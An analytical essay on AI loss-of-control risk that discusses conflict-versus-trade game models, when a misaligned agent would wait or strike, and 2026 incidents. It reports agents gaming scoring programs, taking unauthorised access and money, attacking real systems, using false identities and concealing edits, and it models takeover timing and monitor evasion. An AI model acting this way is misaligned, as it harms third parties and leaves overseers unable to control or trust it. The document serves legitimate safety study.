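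A threat list can include gradual loss of control because its makers only have to ask what could go wrong. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes each risk by features such as whether anybody intends it and how many agents take part. Gradual loss of control fits easily as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event. In one path the paper describes, widespread use of AI leads to job losses, which leave people unable to afford to survive. The paper concludes that much of the remedy lies outside the AI systems, in managing how society adopts them and making sure people's needs are met.

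Passive loss of control, in which people give up decisions and no AI works against oversight, needs its own entry because some lists would miss it. The Institute for Security and Technology's seven indicators are all behaviours of AI systems, so they would give no warning if every system behaved well while people handed over too much control.

The two dangers share some defences. For example, preserving people's skills and legal power to take back a job from an AI system helps whether or not the system is misaligned.

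### Trade instead of conflict

An agent that wants more than people will hand over could offer something in return. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that the law should make this possible by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. These rights are meant to protect people, so the argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious. It concerns systems of roughly human ability, which might win a conflict with people but would run a real risk of losing.

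An AI system is now its owner's property, and the owner may delete or retrain it at will. Salib and Goldstein represent this situation as a game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. For people, attacking includes shutting down or retraining the AI, and for the AI it includes anything that would stop people from pursuing their goals. Both attacks aim to be permanent. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell:

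| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. People face the same payoffs, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

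Only the order of the numbers matters. It reflects the assumptions that attacking benefits the attacker, that it also destroys things of value, that striking is better than having to defend, and that two attacks destroy more than one. Salib and Goldstein admit that other games might fit the situation. They chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape, so it shows what rights might achieve in a bad case. It doesn't show that conflict is the likely result of current law.

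Threatening to punish the AI would not help, since it already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be deleted might help, and Salib and Goldstein consider a law that grants one but still lets people make the AI work for them. In their example, the AI obeys and gets 1,500, while people get 3,500. This is stable only if the AI gets more than the 1,000 it could have by fighting and people get more than the 3,000 they could have by leaving it alone. The two sides therefore need more than 4,000 to share, so no division would work if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because any protection for the AI reduces what they get.

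Contracts are different because both sides can gain. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power. In the model, each contract that both sides honour is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, slightly more than it could have got from a one-sided attack.

This total ignores discounting, which gives later gains less weight. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that discounting would generally just mean more trades were needed, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth a fraction d of the one before, even an endless series is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. An agent that saw more than a 0.06% chance of losing its place between one trade and the next would never expect to reach 5,000. With one trade a day, that is a chance of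 about 20% a year. The payoffs are invented, so the exact threshold doesn't matter, but the calculation shows that peaceful trade is much less attractive to an agent that may not be around to benefit. The right to sue for damage would help by making people more reluctant to delete the agent.

Salib and Goldstein also assume that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, no matter how much it has already earned from trade. A real agent would probably keep its earnings and compare an attack only with the trades still to come. A long history of peaceful trade would then do little to prevent an attack once either side expected the trade to end.

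Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, the model has two equilibria, much like Christiano's. If each side expects the other to trade, both trade, and if each expects an attack, both attack. If an AI thinks people are equally likely to trade or attack, attacking is worth (1,000 + 5,000)/2 = 3,000 to it, so trading is better only if a lifetime of trade is worth more than 6,000. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights early, before AI systems are dangerous, as a sign that people mean to cooperate. They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. In one randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The finding is encouraging, but Israelis and Palestinians have much more in common than people and a misaligned AI might.

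### When trade is not enough

An agent with overwhelming power may not need to trade. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and say that giving it rights would make no difference because "we are dead either way". But they think an agent could be far more capable than people and still gain from trade. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her taxes in half an hour. She hires an accountant who takes an hour and charges $300, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI that was better than people at everything might still pay them to maintain its computers while it did something more valuable.

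This works only if people don't use up whatever the AI is short of. If it is short of computer chips, people make good employees because they don't need advanced chips to live. If it is short of energy, keeping people alive uses energy that it could put to better use, and an AI that could easily take that energy would have a strong reason to let people starve. Legal rights might also make matters worse by letting an AI earn enough to become overwhelmingly powerful. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as requiring AIs not to improve their own abilities without human oversight.

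A comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that as taking over becomes easier, an agent may also gain less from it, because it could get nearly as much by working with people. An agent that could get 99% of what it wanted by agreement would not start a conflict in which it was likely to lose 2%, but it might if it would lose practically nothing.

Both sides would also have to trust the agreement. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI and a company could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because the loser would have no court left to go to. Small contracts are easier to enforce as long as the courts survive.

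*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies a standard theory of war to conflict between people and AI. The theory starts from the fact that war is wasteful. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40%, so both should prefer a peaceful split that gave each side half. But if each side thought it had a 70% chance of winning, each would expect 56%, and no split could satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such misjudgments are especially likely between people and AI, because AI abilities are hard to measure and AI systems hard to interpret. He also expects problems with keeping promises.

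### Whether the agent can afford to wait

Receiving authority and trading for resources are both slow, so they suit an agent that can wait. *Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether an AI can, since further training might change its goals or its developer might abandon it for a better model. People might not care if one strange goal replaced another, but this could be a disaster for the agent.

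The post suggests that an agent would weigh this "goal decay" against its improving chances of success. If p(t) is its chance of success after waiting t years, and λ is the rate at which it risks losing its goals or its place, its overall chance is

e^(−λt) × p(t)

The agent should wait as long as the proportional growth rate of p(t) exceeds λ. Suppose, for illustration, that its chance of success is 5% now and rises by 5 percentage points a year, and that it has a 20% chance each year of losing its goals or its place. If it waits a year, its overall chance of success is 80% of 10%, or 8%. That chance peaks at about 10% if it waits three or four years, then falls. If the yearly risk is 60% instead, waiting a year lowers its chance from 5% to 4%, so it would do better to act at once.

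A developer that frequently replaces its models therefore gives each one less time to gather authority, but also less reason to be patient. This could also change the ranking of the routes, because an agent with little time would give more weight to a quick method such as cyber intrusion, even if patient service would have been safer and more rewarding for an agent with more time.

But being in a hurry doesn't make an attack more likely to work. In the example, the agent's best chance of success is only about 10%, and it could still reject every plan in favour of its best non-rogue option. A commenter on the post similarly argues that few people ever consider taking over the world and that an AI would have other ways to pursue its goals. Another doubts that the first AI able to take over would decide rationally when to act, and says some systems might try too early and others wait too long.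 A third expects any system with a real chance of success to reason quite well. Someone replying largely agrees, but suggests that such a system might still be bad at thinking about its own values and future selves.

The post suggests this is partly good news, because if agents have to act early, the first attempts may come from systems with obvious weaknesses. People would then have a better chance of surviving, and might be able to use defences that a more capable system would have foreseen and countered. Christiano warns that if developers respond to failed attempts by simply training the system not to repeat them, it may learn to behave well, or it may learn only that small attempts fail.

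Replacement would also matter much less to an agent whose successors shared its goals, because they could keep waiting in its place. According to Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, it is hard to know how likely successors are to share those goals. Shared goals would not help an agent that cared about its own survival, and developers could make them less likely by changing how they train each new model.

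An agent that would lose by waiting and has almost no chance of winning might prefer a deal. Redwood Research has in mind systems with at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. People could offer such a system compensation for revealing that it is misaligned and helping to make later systems safe. An AI cannot enforce a contract in court, so an independent foundation would hold the money and represent the AI's interests. A powerful agent with large ambitions might ignore the offer, but an early agent gives up less by accepting, and it can negotiate with people who already exist instead of hoping for help from a future AI.

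*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* expresses more doubt that both sides would gain much. A company might promise an AI a share of future resources that it has no authority to give away, and the AI could not easily prove that it would keep a promise not to seize power. If progress were very fast, people might go almost directly from being able to control the AI without a deal to having nothing big enough to offer it. The post does not treat these problems as ruling out every deal. It recommends starting with deals that both sides can complete soon, such as paying an AI for evidence of misalignment that people can check immediately.

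## Whether present AI systems choose like efficient attackers

Predictions about whether an agent would attack, trade or wait assume it compares its options and picks a good one. Researchers have looked for some of the abilities and tendencies this would require, and in 2026 AI agents misbehaved in ways nobody had planned to study. The agents often went to great lengths to finish a task. There is much less evidence that any of them compared routes to power or had a use for power once the task was over.

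### Laboratory studies up to mid-2025

The 19 studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed cover eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three of the reviewers graded each study on three kinds of validity:

- Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A model that seems to recognise a test may only have memorised the questions.
- Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property or just a part of it.
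- External validity is whether the result would hold outside the test.

The possible grades were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and the reviewers settled disagreements by majority vote. A single "insufficient" grade made a study's evidence "speculative". Without one, a study needed at least two "reasonable" grades to count as strong evidence for or against a property.

Uuk and colleagues then rated each property and worked out how a stricter or more generous rater might have judged it. In the table, "agency" means acting, planning and using tools independently, and "reward hacking" means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

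| Property | Studies for | Studies against | Rating | Stricter rater | More generous rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Agency | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
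| Self-preservation | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 | 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |

The counts add up to 25 because some studies covered more than one property. Uuk and colleagues call loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible" because that is the highest rating any property reached. They did not calculate a combined risk, since nobody knows how the properties would interact.

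The ratings grade only the evidence, so strategic deception could still be rated just "weakly plausible" even if every AI model were willing to deceive people, if researchers had shown this only in contrived tests. None of the studies got a "reasonable" grade for external validity. Uuk and colleagues suspect that this may be impossible to fix for the most dangerous properties, because a realistic enough test would be irresponsible to run.

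The models in these studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, and some of the ratings would probably differ now. The replication rating comes from the Fudan University and RepliBench studies, which had conflicting results, and newer models have since done better on AISI's tests. The two persuasion studies are a randomised trial and an experiment on people working under time pressure. Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger experiments, which are not among the 19 studies, would strengthen the persuasion rating.

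Strategic deception has the broadest support, and even a stricter rater would call it weakly plausible. But in most of the studies, the researchers either told the model to pursue a goal that deception would serve or strongly guided it in that direction. This leaves open whether a model would deceive people to pursue a goal it picked up in training.

Situational awareness matters a great deal to whether an agent can choose like an efficient attacker, because an agent that can't tell a test from real use will misjudge its chances of being caught. The best-designed study in the review found that models lacked this awareness. However, situational awareness is the only property whose rating changes direction depending on how strict the rater is, so the evidence on it isn't safe to rely on.

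Striking results tend to be more influential than null ones, so choosing studies partly for their influence should have made the evidence look stronger. Uuk and colleagues point out that the evidence still looked weak. A smaller concern is that the raters had access to AI-written lists of possible flaws, which may have made their grades agree more than fully independent grades would have.

None of the eight properties is skill at choosing between routes. The two self-preservation studies come closest to testing this, but in one of them a harmful act was the model's only way to preserve its goal, so the result doesn't show that the model prefers that route to another. Neither study tested whether a model would protect itself more subtly, for example by gathering resources or hiding its abilities.

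### What agents did in 2026

The incidents of 2026 provided some of the real-world evidence that responsible experiments could not. Investigators studied the attack on Hugging Face in the most depth. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. They found about 1,200 agents communicating without permission, 700 of which worked together on the attack, according to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026). One of the three investigators, Ajeya Cotra, had expected to find that a few agents had escaped. On the main message board the investigators studied, agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

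The agents had already found a general way to cheat, so Cotra was also wrong to assume that they wanted to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Finding this method took them less than four hours, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by another of the investigators. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheating.

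OpenAI later began publishing other cases, and by mid-October there were 19, mostly from May and June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, a model doing a research task downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially refused it access. In another, a model being tested paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it. Both models wrote notes while working that questioned whether this was ethical or allowed, but went ahead. The second decided that the money was "effectively abandoned".

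Anthropic described four incidents of its own in September. In each, it had told a model that a hacking exercise had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left access open. The models attacked real systems while trying to finish the exercise. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic blamed recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight.

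A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data without the required permission or payment, and bypassed limits on its own web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the earlier ones.

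AISI had a more serious incident while testing Mythos 5 with the model's usual cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately allowed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. In AISI's account of the worst sequence, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used several false identities to influence someone who could approve it. When somebody objected in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anthropic had found no such concealment in its own four cases.

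That sequence would be hard to place in a ranking of routes, because the agent used persuasion as a step towards cyber intrusion.

The largest count of incidents comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, which AISI funds. It recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost double June's number, and more than 1,600 in 2026 by late August, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). Some AI systems allegedly pretended to be their human controllers, or imitated a user's writing style to give themselves permission. Most incidents did no significant harm, but the researchers said a growing share showed more serious deception.

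### Shortcuts without a plan for power

The simplest explanation of these incidents is that the agents were trying to finish their tasks and took whatever way seemed open. This fits the hospital data case, where the model kept nothing that would have made it harder to control. It also fits the Mythos 5 incident, where the model needed an account with an outside service, looked for money to pay for one of the steps, found none, and then found a free way to register. The switch was displacement on a very small scale, and the model needed no goal beyond the exercise to make it.

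The Hugging Face attack fits less well, because days of work by hundreds of agents don't look like a shortcut. But the agents weren't paying for the computing power or giving up anything they valued more. So, unlike human criminals who dislike work, they could find an elaborate plan attractive even when the only reward was a better score.

The agents may not have been comparing plans, though. Forlini reports that Bengio thinks earlier training may have taught OpenAI's agents to cheat, because a scoring program that fails to detect cheating rewards it and so makes it more likely next time. An agent trained this way might use a method because it had worked before, even if another would now be easier or safer. Its training history could then predict its behaviour better than any estimate of the most efficient route.

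To tell a habit from a choice, researchers can change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic did something like this by restarting its models partway through the incidents with altered evidence:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.
- Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
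- An internal research model had stopped by itself in the original incident when it realised the systems were real, but in most of the reruns it continued.

These results don't suggest that the models were efficient planners. The internal model's behaviour varied so much between runs that one run would have been a poor predictor of the next. The changes also affected how wrong an attack looked, not how much work it took or how likely somebody was to notice. We can therefore learn about the models' inhibitions from these experiments, but little about how they would respond to an easier or safer route.

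### The same habit with a worse goal

An agent that is only trying to finish a task can still be dangerous. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, commenting on alignment problems that OpenAI had disclosed, objects to treating them mainly as practical problems for particular uses of the models. He argues that a model has the most classic alignment failure if it will use "early forms of instrumental convergence" to complete a task, against its instructions and its user's obvious wishes.

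The incidents support him to some extent. Agents looked for money, used false identities and recruited other agents, all of which would also help an agent trying to escape its developer's control. An agent with a lasting goal that conflicted with what people wanted wouldn't need to learn a new way of behaving.

But an agent's goal strongly affects what it would do next. Anthropic's incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of work per run, and an agent that cares only about the exercise has no use for stolen access once the exercise ends. The danger could grow even without malicious goals if people gave similar agents tasks that lasted for years, because the agents would have a reason to keep whatever helped them.

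Some evidence also suggests that models don't always keep to the assigned task. Case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describe models acting on motivations of their own against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model or influence an evaluation. These are test scenarios, with the same problem of external validity that Uuk and colleagues found elsewhere, but they do show that we can't always assume a model was only finishing its task.

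After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for independent investigations of serious incidents. The Decoder reports that one central question would be what "motives" had driven the agents. To answer it, investigators would need much more than a description of the damage. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. Even an agent's written reasoning might not show why it acted. In July, Anthropic said its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, but in September it said it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models had written.

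### The dispute over "rogue" agents

Glyn Moody argues in Techdirt that the word "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that is great for headlines but hides important issues. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* similarly says that the cause of Anthropic's incidents "was not a model deciding to break out", but a test environment that accidentally gave the model false information, which the model treated as true.

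The incidents could not have happened without the mistake in the environment, and Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented them. But the claim that the model simply believed what it was told is too generous. Mythos 5 had considerable evidence that it was on the real internet, and Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and attacked anyway.

Some people were suspicious of the Hugging Face story. Willison (2026) called the incident an "accidental cyberattack" and linked to a commentary by Martin Alderson, who asked in the title whether it was the first known runaway AI agent or "a very bad marketing stunt". The investigators' report a month later makes a marketing stunt hard to believe.

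Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* says that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied, and describes it as the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system designing and successfully carrying out such an attack. (The column's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) Cotra thinks the attack was a major warning shot, and writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that it "might be the last one we get". A reader of the same post suggested a less dramatic explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found that hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped.

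Much of this dispute is about what "rogue" means. The agents did go rogue in the sense of breaking rules and gaining access that nobody intended, but the real incidents show little sign of agents rebelling against people to pursue an aim of their own. Moody is right that the word makes people imagine a rebellion, but a swarm that attacks another company to pass a test is alarming whether or not we call it rogue.

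The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* avoids some of this difficulty by classifying behaviour. It calls the access Claude gained to real systems a clear case of unauthorised resource acquisition, a label that applies regardless of why the agent wanted it.

### The incidents nobody notices

People can report only the incidents they notice, so reports will overrepresent careless agents. Suppose agents misbehave carelessly 100 times and carefully 100 times, and monitors catch 90% of the careless cases but only 5% of the careful ones. The reports would describe 90 careless cases and five careful ones, so almost 95% of the known incidents would be careless, although the true share was half.

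METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. No agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. Present agents may be unable or unwilling to do so, or METR may never hear about the ones that succeed. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or report. These possible gaps in the record are a serious problem for testing attacker-efficiency reasoning, which is largely about agents that avoid being noticed.

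Companies have missed even fairly careless AI behaviour for months. OpenAI disclosed four cases in mid-October, three of which it had discovered only two or three months after they happened. In another incident, its agents used somebody else's wiki to work together, which the public learned from an outside report. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company as saying that it had considered the behaviour similar to cases it had already shared, and that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

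The counts also depend on what companies choose to publish. Of the 24 cases that METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. This difference may only reflect how much each company wrote about its models, so it does not show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often.

The Observatory's figures depend on what people post on the social network X, as its researchers acknowledge. If people gave agents 50% more work in July than in June and became a third more likely to post about a problem, the number of reports would double without any rise in misbehavior per task. The second change is plausible because the Hugging Face attack became public in July.

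*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), an earlier study behind the Observatory, has the same limitation. According to OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*, it found 698 incidents in more than 180,000 transcripts posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026, and the number rose 4.9-fold over the period. That is about 0.4% of the transcripts, but it isn't the rate in ordinary use, because people are more likely to share a conversation when something odd happens. The study still shows that such behaviour occurs outside laboratories, which is what Shaffer Shane and colleagues set out to find.

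Incident reports are also a poor guide to which route agents prefer. Many of the worst cases happened during hacking exercises, in which the model's job was to break into something, so we should expect cyber intrusion to feature heavily. An agent that misled its supervisor in an ordinary conversation might leave nothing that looked like an incident.

Companies can reduce the problem by searching all their records instead of waiting for somebody to notice an incident. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of its four incidents. It then scanned about 481 million for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by that scan. The review found no further cases as severe as the four. This is good evidence that such attacks over the internet were rare in those records, but the scan wasn't designed to find an agent that manipulated people without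 going online.

An automated search can also be fooled. When Anthropic tested some of its new monitors on the old incidents, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. As far as Anthropic could tell, the model had not been trying to deceive a monitor, and an agent that was trying might be better at it. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that people's ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

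AISI's test avoids part of the selection problem because we know how many runs there were. AISI and Anthropic recognised behaviour that went beyond the task in nine of the 43 runs, or about 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. That is an alarmingly high rate for one model in one exercise with its safeguards off, but it is weak evidence about other models or ordinary work. The count could also miss an agent that had decided its best route to power was to do the exercise properly and earn people's trust, because its run would be among the other 34.
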